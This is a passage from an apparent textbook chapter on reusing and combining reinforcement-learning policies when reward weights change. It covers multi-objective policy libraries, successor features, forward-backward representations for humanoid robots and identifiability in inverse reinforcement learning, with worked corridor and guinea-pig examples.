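A library that adds policies only as users arrive has none made for the next user. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where preparing all the policies in advance would be better. A public transport system has to weigh commuters' time against pollution, and it pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly. Making a new plan every day may take too much computing. The operator can instead compute a set of policies once that contains an optimal one for any price, then look up the right one each morning.

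Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, showed how to compute such a set. They introduce the problem with a guinea pig in a familiar maze. The maze has four stashes of food, and the guinea pig can eat only one before the experimenter removes the animal. Location 1 holds only hay, location 2 only carrot, and locations 3 and 4 a little of both. Of three guinea pigs, Chester likes only hay, Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally.

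| Location | Hay | Carrot | Worth to Chester | Worth to Milo | Worth to Louis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

If the two weights add up to 1, a guinea pig with a weight above 0.6 on hay should run to location 1, one with a weight above 0.6 on carrot should run to location 2, and all the others should go to location 3. No guinea pig should go to location 4, because for any weights at least one other stash is worth more. This is true even though location 4 is the second choice for both Chester and Louis, and no single stash is better on both foods. A planner can therefore delete location 4 before the weights are known.

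Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, the highest total reward available from there. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm instead stores a set of value vectors, one for each way of continuing that is best under some weights. To update the set for an action, the algorithm collects the vectors of all the actions in the next state, discards those that are not best under any weights, multiplies the rest by γ and adds the features earned on the step. If chance decides the next state, it averages over the possible next states. The surviving vectors are corners of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points.

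In the corridor, with positive weights, the procedure takes three rounds. The first finds the vector (1, 0) for stepping left from cell 2 and (0, 1) for stepping right from cell 4. The second gives cell 3 the vectors (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The third adds (0, 0.81) to cell 2, for going right to fetch the book, and (0.81, 0) to cell 4, for going left to fetch the cup. It also generates (0.81, 0) in cell 2, for stepping right and then coming back for the cup, but discards it because (1, 0) is better. Afterward, a robot in any cell can serve any user with positive weights without further learning, by multiplying two vectors by the weights and taking the larger result.

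Barrett and Narayanan also tried a grid in which an agent leaves its home base, collects one or both of two resources and carries them back. Two cells hold enemies. Each time the agent enters one, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. If attacked, it receives a penalty and loses everything it is carrying. A grid of ten cells with four moves in each would have more than a million deterministic policies. In their grid, only six policies were optimal for at least one set of non-negative weights. One avoids both enemies and fetches only the second resource, while another fetches both resources and passes through both enemy cells.

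Covering every set of priorities takes steeply more computation as the number of features grows. The authors bound the extra work per update by n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where n is the number of vectors on the hull, d is the number of features and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. With ten vectors, the bound is ten thousand for four features and a million for six. They consider five or fewer features manageable, and faster methods exist for two and three. If all of the users' weights must be positive, the algorithm needs only part of the hull, which they estimate reduces the work by a factor of 2 for each feature. In the worst case, every policy is optimal for some set of priorities, so all of them must be stored.

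A complete set can also be used without anyone stating weights. Roijers and colleagues point out that people often find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives. In their example, a committee must decide whether to build a train line that would spoil a beautiful view, and its members disagree. The planner can remove the options that would be wrong under all weights and show the committee the rest.

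### Outcomes that no weights select

Removing location 4 is right only if users value things as weighted sums. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example where a similar removal would be a mistake. A robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can give three rides in A, drive to B and give two rides there, or give one ride in A, drive to B and give one ride there. The outcomes, written as (rides in A, rides in B), are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

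Someone who wants both neighbourhoods to get a taxi would choose (1, 1), but no positive weights a and b lead to that choice. For (1, 1) to be at least as good as (3, 0), we need a + b ≥ 3a, so b must be at least twice a. For it to be at least as good as (0, 2), we need a + b ≥ 2b, so a must be at least as large as b. These conditions cannot both hold. If both weights are 1, for example, staying in A scores 3 and the balanced plan scores 2. As the weight on B rises, the taxi switches directly from serving only A to serving only B.

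This is because a weighted sum depends only on averages. If the taxi served only A on 40% of days and only B on the other 60%, it would average 1.2 rides per day in each neighbourhood, more than the balanced plan gives in either. But alternating is clearly worse for a person in A who needs a ride today, since on most days no taxi comes.

Peng and colleagues score a day with the Nash social welfare, which for two neighbourhoods is the square root of the product of their rides. The balanced day scores 1 and the other two score 0. The alternating taxi would score 1.2 if the same formula were applied to its long-run averages, even though each of its days scores 0. So with nonlinear preferences, a designer has to decide whether fairness should hold on each day or only over many days. This question does not arise with weighted sums, because the average of the daily scores equals the score of the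 average day.

The method for computing the stored vectors also fails when preferences are nonlinear, because the best action then depends on what the robot has already earned. Suppose the robot scores outcomes by their product and can choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). Looking only ahead, it should choose (1, 1). But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should choose (10, 0). Two robots in the same state may therefore need to act differently. The taxi also needs to act differently on two visits to A, because the balanced plan gives a ride there the first time and drives away the second.

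Including the rewards collected so far and the time remaining in the state fixes this problem. Peng and colleagues do this and round the collected rewards to a grid, which keeps the number of cases manageable if there are few features and small changes in reward cause only small changes in welfare. Adding a feature for "both neighbourhoods served today" would also let a weighted sum express the preference, provided that the state recorded where the taxi had been. Either way, the designer has to anticipate the preference. A library built only from weighted sums of rides need not include the balanced plan, however many users it serves.

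### The strategy game

Mehta and colleagues examined how much an old policy helps with learning a new one when rewards are weighted sums, using a simplified real-time strategy game. The game takes place on a grid with three forests, two gold mines, a home base and an enemy base. A single peasant gathers wood and gold, carries them home and fights enemies that appear at random. The weights set the relative value of wood, gold and damage to the enemy.

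They compared two learners. The "flat" learner has a single value function for the whole game. The hierarchical learner divides the game into subtasks. Its top level chooses between harvesting, depositing, attacking and idling. Harvesting and depositing both use a navigation subtask, which chooses single steps north, south, east or west. Each subtask has its own values and uses only the part of the state relevant to it, so navigation uses only the peasant's location.

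Both learners used the 2005 method of storing policies and starting from the best one. In the test, every component had a weight of 0.5. Before the test, each learner practised with 0 to 10 other randomly drawn sets of weights, and Mehta and colleagues averaged the results over 10 such sequences.

Without practice, both learners were slow. After a single earlier task, the hierarchical learner mastered the test very quickly, while the flat learner did worse than if it had started from scratch. This is negative transfer, the effect that Konidaris and colleagues produced by moving a beacon. With only one policy in the library, each learner copied it whether or not it suited the new weights. The flat learner then had to unlearn values throughout the game. The hierarchical learner could keep its knowledge of how to walk to a gold mine, which is the same whatever gold is worth, and revise mainly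 the choice of where to go. Both learners improved as they practised with more weights.

Both learners also build a model of the dynamics, which remains valid when the weights change, so some of the benefit of practice must come from the model. To separate this from the benefit of stored policies, Mehta and colleagues repeated the experiment with learners that kept the model but never stored a policy. Practice still helped both learners. The hierarchical learner did better with stored policies than without them. The flat learner did slightly worse with them, so its gain from practice in this experiment came from the model.

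In a later version of the work, the journal article *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) report significant transfer for both flat and hierarchical learners, with the hierarchical learner still ahead. The earlier negative result is therefore better read as a warning about libraries with very few policies than as evidence against flat learners. Starting afresh when no stored policy scores well would be a simple precaution, which the early version did not take.

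The hierarchy also saves memory. Before storing a new policy, the learner compares each subtask with the versions it already has and, if the values are nearly the same, stores only a reference to the old one. But someone has to design the subtasks, and a poor division can rule out the best policy. For example, the quickest way out of a building may depend on which airport a traveler is going to, so a single "leave the building" subtask could pick the wrong door. Mehta and colleagues suggest making each exit a separate subtask.

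### Neural networks and weights that keep moving

The early methods kept their values in tables, which are impractical when the robot sees the world through a camera. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks in two ways. The first extended the 2005 method by using a separate network for each stored policy. The second used a single network that takes the objective weights as an extra input and outputs a vector of Q-values. They trained this network on each past step twice, once with the current objective weights and once with earlier ones, so that it would learn the new task without forgetting the old ones.

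Their test was Minecart, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at its base, while the prices of the ores and of fuel change. Seven policies are optimal, each in a different region of the weights. The weights either jumped every 50,000 steps or drifted continuously, reaching a new random target every ten episodes. The table shows the average regret (the shortfall from the optimal value) per episode over the last 250,000 steps.

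| Learner | Rare jumps | Constant drift |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained only on the current weights | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| A stored network for each policy | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network with the weights as input | 0.068 | 0.064 |

When the weights stayed fixed for long periods, the library eventually performed as well as the single network, though it took longer. When the weights drifted, it performed worse than using no library. The method compares policies by their learned values, but the weights changed before any network could learn these values accurately. As a result, it kept old networks whose value estimates were too high and discarded newer, more accurate ones. The 2005 procedure assumes that learning settles before the next change, which did not happen when the weights drifted.

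All three learners in the table also used a modified replay buffer. An ordinary buffer fills with steps from the current task, so when the weights change, it may hold nothing relevant to the new task. Abels and colleagues set aside part of the memory for complete episodes whose outcomes differed as much as possible. This reduced the library's final regret from 0.139 to 0.063 when the weights jumped occasionally. It made little difference to the single network when the weights drifted constantly, since recent experience was already varied.

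Later work has mostly used a single network, and some of it has returned to the practical problems that the early papers used as tests. *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* (Heo, 2025) found that agents trained under varying preferences handled a range of preferences significantly better than agents trained under a fixed one. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) presents a routing method for networks of small battery-powered devices. An emergency alert has to arrive reliably, while routine monitoring should save energy, and the priorities can switch while the network is running. The method is fully distributed, so it can react to the switch without a central controller.

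*Learning What Matters Now* (2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the weights. Its agent infers them from the vectors of returns it receives and feeds the estimate to a policy that takes weights as input. This agent performed better than agents with fixed weights after sudden changes of objective in queueing, maze and continuous-control tasks.

The list of features can change too, as it did when user C wanted the corridor swept. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) handles only the case where all objectives belong to one family, such as reaching a target. Each objective has its own policy, and on every step the policies bid for the right to act, bidding higher in more urgent situations. When a target appears or disappears, the system adds or removes a copy of the policy. This would not help with C, because sweeping a cell forever is a different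 kind of objective from fetching something once.

Giving each objective its own policy can again lead the system to miss compromises. Abels and colleagues had tried learning the best Q-values for each objective separately and adding them up using the weights, but this performed poorly except where one objective far outweighed the rest. In the guinea pig's maze, a policy trained only on hay would run to location 1 and one trained only on carrot would run to location 2, so Louis would miss the mixed stash at location 3 whichever policy won the auction. The auction system therefore trains its policies together, and each must learn to take the other objectives into account when it acts and bids.

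## Successor features and choosing among old policies

With the libraries in the previous section, the robot picks one stored policy when a new user arrives and continues learning from there. Barreto and colleagues instead let the robot consult all of its stored policies at every step. This requires the Q-values of each old policy under the new reward, which successor features provide with very little computation.

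### Successor features

Barreto and colleagues trace the idea to the successor representation, introduced by Peter Dayan in 1993, which describes a state by how often the system will later visit each state if it follows a fixed policy. In the corridor, the always-left policy takes the robot from cell 3 into cell 2 on the first step and into cell 1 on the second, so the discounted visit counts are 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 1 and 0 for the other cells. To calculate the policy's value for a user, we multiply each count by the user's reward for entering that cell and add up the results. The total is 0.9 for A, who wants the cup in cell 1, and 0 for C, who wants the robot to sweep cell 4.

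Most environments have too many states to count like this, and few users care about more than a handful of events. Successor features count reward features instead of states:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the lists of feature values on each step, for a system that takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights w, then

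Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

So one dot product gives the old policy's Q-value for any new weights. The value vectors in the previous section were the successor features of the action the policy takes. Choosing between actions also requires the successor features of the actions it would not take.

Successor features satisfy the same kind of equation as Q-values, with the features in place of the reward:

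ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))].

A robot can learn successor features with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. When the reward changes, the robot has to relearn only the weights. It can do this by fitting the rewards it receives to the features it observes.

Suppose the corridor robot has stored the always-left and always-right policies, and a user arrives who weights cups at 0.3 and books at 0.7. The table shows the successor features in cell 3 and the resulting Q-values.

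| First step from cell 3 | Always left afterwards | Always right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0), worth 0.27 | (0, 0.729), worth 0.51 |
| Right | (0.729, 0), worth 0.22 | (0, 0.9), worth 0.63 |

The highest number in the table is 0.63, so the robot goes right.

### Generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement means taking the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy. The resulting policy can follow one old policy in some states and another elsewhere. It is not obvious that such a mixture performs well, because each Q-value is the expected return if the robot follows a single old policy after the first step.

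The proof closely follows that of the ordinary policy improvement theorem. Let Qᵢ be the Q-values of the stored policy πᵢ under the new reward, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest of them for each state and action, and let π be the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_max. For any stored policy,

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))]
≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, πᵢ(s′))]
≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, π(s′))].

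The second line holds because Q_max is at least as large as any single Qᵢ, and the third because π picks the action with the highest Q_max. The last expression does not depend on i, so it is also at least as large as Q_max(s, a). Applying this inequality repeatedly to the Q_max inside the expectation, as in the earlier proof, gives

Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q_max(s, a).

The combined policy is therefore at least as good as every stored policy, in every state. If the stored Q-values are off by at most η, the guarantee weakens by 2η/(1 − γ), the same amount as with a single policy. Taking a maximum favours whichever policy the robot overestimates, so the algorithm that Barreto and colleagues tested keeps correcting the successor features of whichever old policy determined the latest action.

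In the previous section, the corridor robot needed four policies to serve every user with positive weights from every cell. With generalised policy improvement, it needs to store only two, always-left and always-right. When the weights are equal, for instance, it goes left from cell 2, where the cup is worth 0.5 and the book 0.405, and right from cell 4, although neither stored policy does both.

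The mixture can also be worth more than any old policy from the same starting point. Suppose the robot keeps working after it has collected one object, and its state records which objects it has collected. One stored policy fetches only the cup and the other only the book, so each is worth 0.45 to a user with equal weights. If the robot breaks the tie in cell 3 by going left, it takes the cup on its second step. The cup policy can then earn no further reward, so the robot switches to the book policy and reaches the book four steps later. The total is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.75, compared with 0.45 for following either stored policy throughout.

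### Distance from the old weights

The theorem compares the new policy only with the old ones, which may all be bad for the new user. Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy. If the robot has stored an optimal policy for each of several sets of weights, its loss under new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + η),

where d is the straight-line distance from w to the nearest old weights and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector on any step.

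This follows from two earlier results. The combined policy is at least as good as the policy stored for the nearest weights, apart from the penalty for errors. That policy's loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) by the general bound, where ε is the largest difference between the two rewards on any step. Since the two rewards differ only in their weights, ε is at most φ_max × d.

For the user with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the nearest old weights are B's, at a distance of about 0.42. With exact Q-values, the new bound is 8.5, which is looser than the general bound of 6 for the same pair of tasks. The general bound is 6 because the two rewards never differ by more than 0.3. The true loss is 0. But the new bound needs only the weights, whereas finding ε requires checking every state and action, and it automatically uses the closest of many stored tasks.

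In principle, a designer could use the bound to plan a library that serves every possible user, by spacing the stored weights closely enough. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the corridor, every user's weights would have to lie within 0.005 of some stored weights. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, that takes 142 policies, although two are enough to keep the loss that low.

### An object behind a side door

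Suppose cell 3 also has a side door into an alcove, and one step beyond the alcove is a lamp. Reaching the lamp ends the episode, as with the other objects. Neither stored policy ever fetches the lamp, and from the alcove both step back into the corridor. A new user has weights of 0.1 on cups, 0 on books and 1 on lamps. The best policy for this user goes through the door and takes the lamp on the second step, for a value of 0.9.

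A robot using generalised policy improvement never gets there. Going left is worth 0.09. Going through the door and then following the always-left policy is worth only 0.073, because the robot steps back into the corridor and reaches the cup on its fourth step. Every Q-value in cell 3 has a lamp count of 0, so the robot goes left and earns 0.09 instead of the possible 0.9. The guarantee still holds, because no stored policy could have earned more than 0.09.

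If the lamp were in the alcove, one step from cell 3, the robot would find it. Each stored Q-value covers one freely chosen action followed by the old policy's actions, so going through the door would have a lamp count of 1. Reaching a lamp two steps away requires two new actions in a row, which no old policy's Q-value covers.

Exploration can get the robot through the door. In their navigation experiments, Barreto and colleagues had the learner take a random action 15% of the time. With three actions available in cell 3, a robot that explored at this rate would go through the door by chance on about 5% of its visits to that cell. Once in the alcove, it would see the lamp one step away and take it. It could then learn a policy for this user and add that policy to the library.

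### Navigation and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated flat with four rooms. The learner started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest one. On the way it could pick up any of 12 objects by passing over them. The objects belonged to three classes, each with its own reward drawn at random between −1 and 1. New class rewards replaced the old ones every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all, and the learner received a signal at each change.

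Barreto and colleagues compared successor features with ordinary Q-learning and a version of Probabilistic Policy Reuse that could draw on all earlier policies. Over 30 runs, policy reuse earned about twice as much reward per task as Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice as much as policy reuse. They tuned every method, trying 27 configurations of policy reuse and 9 of their own, so the gap is unlikely to come from poor tuning of policy reuse. They also found that Q-learning did significantly better when it discarded its old values at each change. Rewards could switch from positive to negative, so the previous task's values were evidently a poor starting point.

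Successor features help even without generalised policy improvement, because an old policy's values under the new weights are a better starting point than arbitrary numbers. To separate the two effects, Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the choice among old policies switched off. The learner still beat policy reuse at first, but the two later performed equally well, whereas the full method kept its lead.

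The learner also worked with imperfect features. One version learned its features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. It reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active in more places and so gave more frequent feedback. In another test, Barreto and colleagues added 15 worthless objects and random noise to the features, and both lowered the rewards gradually.

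The second experiment used a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to move its tip to a target. The arm trained on four of 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each. The baseline was DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with the target's coordinates as an input. With successor features, the arm soon performed nearly optimally on whichever target it was practising. It also improved on all the others, including the eight reserved for testing.

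This is good evidence for combining policies, but the test targets were not entirely new to the arm. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the arm learned to predict its distance from the test targets throughout training. It also received the correct weights for each test. A household robot would rarely have such a complete list of what future users might want.

### Rewards outside the list of features

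Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to rewards that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. The robot acts on the closest reward that its features can express. Its loss under the true reward is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (m + n + η),

where m is the largest mismatch between the true reward and the expressible one on any step, and n is the largest difference between the expressible reward and that of the nearest stored task. The proof replaces the true reward with the expressible one, applies the earlier bound, and then switches back. Each replacement costs at most m/(1 − γ).

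For a user who wants the book but also gives a reward of 0.01 for entering cell 4, the mismatch adds at most 0.2 to the bound. For user C, whose sweeping reward lies outside the features altogether, m is at least 1 and the bound is at least 20. The theorem still applies, but the bound is not useful because even C's best policy is worth only 5.26.

The 2018 paper also proposes a simple choice of features: the rewards of tasks the robot has already practised. If these base tasks are varied enough, any reward that the original features could express is also a weighted sum of the base rewards. A policy's successor features are then its ordinary Q-values on each base task. In the corridor, the features, cups and books, are exactly the rewards of A and B. Using base rewards as features avoids having to train neural networks to learn features and successor features together, which is unstable because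 each depends on the other.

The experiment used a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each episode lasted a minute. The learner saw only camera images from its own position. Whenever it picked up an object, another of the same type appeared somewhere in the room. The learner first practised base tasks with only positive rewards, then faced nine tests with positive, negative or mixed rewards. It performed well almost at once because it only had to estimate four weights. The comparison learners used the same network design but had to learn new Q-values, and some eventually caught up or did better.

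A second version of the method also learned a new policy for each test and could choose it alongside the old ones. This version did best on almost all the tests. It kept switching between the old policies when all the rewards were positive, but gradually shifted to the new policy when some were negative. Old policies trained only to collect things were a useful start for a user who wanted to avoid some of those things, but further training was still needed.

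Barreto and colleagues then replaced the base tasks with a set in which hats and balloons always had the same reward. This hurt performance on some tests where the two had different rewards, but the effect was generally small. They also point out that a complete set of features doesn't ensure useful policies. Suppose every base task punishes the learner for collecting one type of object. A weighted sum of the base rewards can still express any user's wishes if negative weights are allowed. But standing still is optimal in every base task, so the library may contain only policies that stand still, and combining them will not produce one that collects things. Similarly, the robot at the side door could calculate what the lamp was worth to the user, but none of its policies fetched it.

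### Which policies to store

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) give a procedure for choosing the policies in advance. They observe that successor features are the same as the value vectors of multi-objective learning. A library is therefore complete if, for any weights, it contains a policy that is optimal from the start. Barrett and Narayanan computed such libraries for known environments. Generalised policy improvement produces a policy at least as good as the best stored one, so with a complete library that policy is optimal too.

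The procedure builds the library by first learning a policy for each extreme user, who cares about only one feature. It then looks at "corners", the weights where the best stored policy changes. In the guinea pig maze, the extreme users are Chester, who runs to the hay, and Milo, who runs to the carrot. Louis likes both foods equally, so his weights are a corner, where Chester's and Milo's policies tie at 0.5. Alegre and colleagues use an older theorem to show that the library's largest shortfall must occur at a corner. Between corners, the best stored score follows a straight line, while the best achievable score curves upwards or is also straight, so the gap between them is greatest at one end.

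If there are several corners, the procedure uses the scores it already knows to estimate which one could offer the most improvement, and starts there. No stash can be worth more than 1 to Chester or to Milo, so none can be worth more than 1 to Louis, and the gain is at most 0.5. Training for Louis finds the mixed stash at location 3, worth 0.6. This creates two new corners, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on hay. The known scores limit the gain at each corner to at most 0.08, and training finds no improvement at either. The procedure stops after five rounds of training, with three policies stored and none for location 4. It would also have solved the problem of the lamp, because one of its first three imaginary users in the corridor would have wanted only lamps.

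The guarantee of optimality requires learning an optimal policy in each round. If the policies fall short of optimal by a small amount, the finished library may fall short by the same amount. Alegre and colleagues also assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Rescaling can make them add up to 1, but a user who wants the robot to avoid something puts a negative weight on that feature, so the designer would have to add the feature's negative to the list.

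They compared the procedure with choosing the next task at random and with always training on the task where the current library scores lowest. The lowest-scoring task is sometimes a hard one for which no better policy exists, and in their tests the lowest-score method stopped improving too early. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid where a submarine weighs the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, generalised policy improvement needed only three stored policies to reproduce the complete set. On a simulated arm with four targets, the procedure solved the problem after five rounds, while the other methods had not solved it after fifteen. In the four-room flat, however, training on the lowest-scoring task did better for the first five rounds, so a designer who can train only a few policies might prefer it.

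### Learning policies before anyone names a reward

All these methods need a list of features and require the robot to practise particular tasks. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, remove both requirements. The system first explores without a reward and learns a family of policies, each labelled by a vector z. When someone supplies a reward, a short calculation turns it into a z, and the robot follows the corresponding policy without further training, which researchers call "zero-shot" use.

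The method learns a compressed version of Dayan's visit counts. It trains two functions, F and B, each of which outputs a vector with a fixed number of entries, so that for every policy π_z

discounted visits to s′ after taking a in s ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. To get a Q-value for a new reward r, we multiply the visits to each state by its reward and add up the results. F does not depend on s′, so we can take it out of the sum:

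Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data.

During training, each policy π_z learns to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z)·z. Setting z to z_r therefore gives a policy trained to choose actions with a high Q-value under r.

In a corridor of five cells, vectors with five entries would be enough to make the formula exact. Each z could list the rewards for entering the cells, so C's would have a 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The system could also handle the lamp if the training covered the alcove, because it would have practised policies for many values of z, including ones that reward only the lamp's cell. A real robot has far too many states for an exact formula. With a limited number of entries, the functions keep the broad pattern of where the robot goes but lose finer distinctions, so two rewards that differ in small details may lead to the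 same policy.

### A humanoid robot that accepts new rewards

Developers have applied this approach to humanoid robots under the name "behavioural foundation models". *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes an early example, Meta Motivo, which makes a simulated body imitate motions, reach poses and pursue new rewards without further training. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints.

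They trained a single policy in simulation, with a z of 256 entries. To make it work on hardware, they varied masses, friction and other physical properties during training and added noise to the sensors. They also gave the learner extra rewards for moving like the people in a set of 40 motion recordings, and penalties for behaviour such as straining a joint to its limit. These extra rewards and penalties are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. The robot balances the reward that a user requests against natural and safe movement, which seems a reasonable compromise for a machine that can fall on someone.

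The simulated tests covered 24 rewards for tasks such as walking at a given speed, turning, crouching and raising the arms, including combinations of these. Each reward was at most 1 per step, so a policy could earn at most 500 in a 500-step episode. The policy averaged 221.9 in the simulator used for training and 207.3 in a different one. An idealised version, which had full information about the robot's state and trained without the physical variations, averaged 299.3.

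The adjustments for hardware reduced performance by about 26% on new rewards, but by 2.5% on imitating motions and 11% on reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rewards that require fairly precise behaviour and give little credit for near misses. They suspect that the step that turns a reward into a z also contributes. It uses a random sample of states, so different samples can produce different policies for the same reward. Results were fairly consistent for slow walking, but for standing still, a few samples led to very poor performance.

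The source of the sample also mattered. In further simulations, states from the human recordings gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, which the recordings contain. States from the robot's own training gave better policies for less common requests, such as rotating on the spot or moving in a crouch. A user's reward therefore works best when the sample includes enough states to which the reward gives different values.

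On the physical robot, Li and colleagues tried rewards for body speed and direction, wrist height and pelvis height. The robot walked, sat, crouched and raised its arms as requested. When they added two rewards together, it did both things, such as walking backwards with its arms up. They describe these tests as qualitative checks on a few selected tasks, so the results show that the method can work outside simulation but not how reliably.

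With an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds. This failure is unsurprising, because successor features assume fixed dynamics and a heavier torso changes them. Li and colleagues then searched for a better z by trying candidates in simulation, without retraining the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. This suggests that the family of policies contained a suitable one that the formula for z did not find. Li and colleagues also note that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the motions used in training.

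Other humanoid systems avoid rewards altogether. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) contrasts the forward-backward approach with policies that take a target, such as a pose or a motion to follow, and builds on the second kind. *OMG* (2026) points out that models like Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero operate close to the level of individual movements, and adds a separate system that translates language, audio or human motion into movements for the robot to carry out. Fetching a book from another room would need such a system on top of the policies for walking and reaching. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends forward-backward methods towards wishes that a sum of rewards cannot express, such as the fair taxi service in the previous section.

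Even when the robot needs no further training, someone has to supply the reward. Li and colleagues used 400,000 sampled states to calculate each z. A computer can score them all if the reward is a formula for wrist height. A person who wants the kitchen tidied "properly" cannot write such a formula or rate hundreds of thousands of states by hand.

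## Rewards inferred from a user's behaviour

A user who cannot write down a reward for tidying a kitchen may still be able to tidy one while the robot watches. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrated policy. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their actions. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* stands for the optimal Q-values and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Maximum causal entropy assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, so they avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who takes a slow direct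 train because the faster route has connections to miss. The robot can then train on the inferred reward as usual, which may produce sensible behaviour where copying the demonstration would fail.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Under the 1999 theorem, adding a potential to a reward never changes the best policies, so designers can add one safely, but optimal behaviour cannot reveal whether a user's reward contains one. User B walks right to the book from every cell of the corridor. B's reward explains this, but so does the same reward doubled or with a potential added. More demonstrations would not distinguish these rewards, because they all lead to the same walk.

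A reward of 0 everywhere also explains the user's behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. To rule out this reward, Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal user takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so a user who never steps left must consider left worse. Skalse and Abate prove that without this assumption, optimal behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal.

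Skalse and colleagues worked out what each type of evidence leaves open, even in unlimited amounts. Besides potentials, they need two other changes of reward. Redistribution alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the expected reward the same. If an action had two equally likely outcomes, for example, one could add 5 to the reward for one and subtract 5 from the other. Redistribution also covers any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen. An optimality-preserving change allows much more. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state as its new optimal value, then pick any reward R′ such that

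E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. The same actions stay best, but the others can fall short by any amount.

| Evidence | Changes of reward it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| An optimal user's choices in every state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy user's choices in every state | Potentials and redistribution |
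| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Exact total rewards of complete routes | Potentials that are 0 in all starting states, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of routes | Changes to impossible steps |

The guinea pig example shows how the first two rows differ. Louis values the four stashes of food at 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55. If he always runs to location 3, an observer learns that it is his favourite but not how he ranks the others. If he is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, he runs to location 3 about 43% of the time, to location 4 about 26%, and to each of the others about 16%. From these frequencies, the observer can work out how he ranks all four stashes and how much their values differ.

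Whether the missing information matters depends on what the inferred reward will be used for. Someone who only wants to send Louis to his favourite stash doesn't need to know his second choice unless the experimenter closes location 3. Skalse and colleagues count evidence as sufficient for a purpose if every reward consistent with it gives the same result for that purpose. Most of the evidence they study is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the user gave the demonstrations. Ranking all policies, which matters whenever training stops short of the optimum, requires more information. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy user reveals the full ranking, but that an optimal user generally does not.

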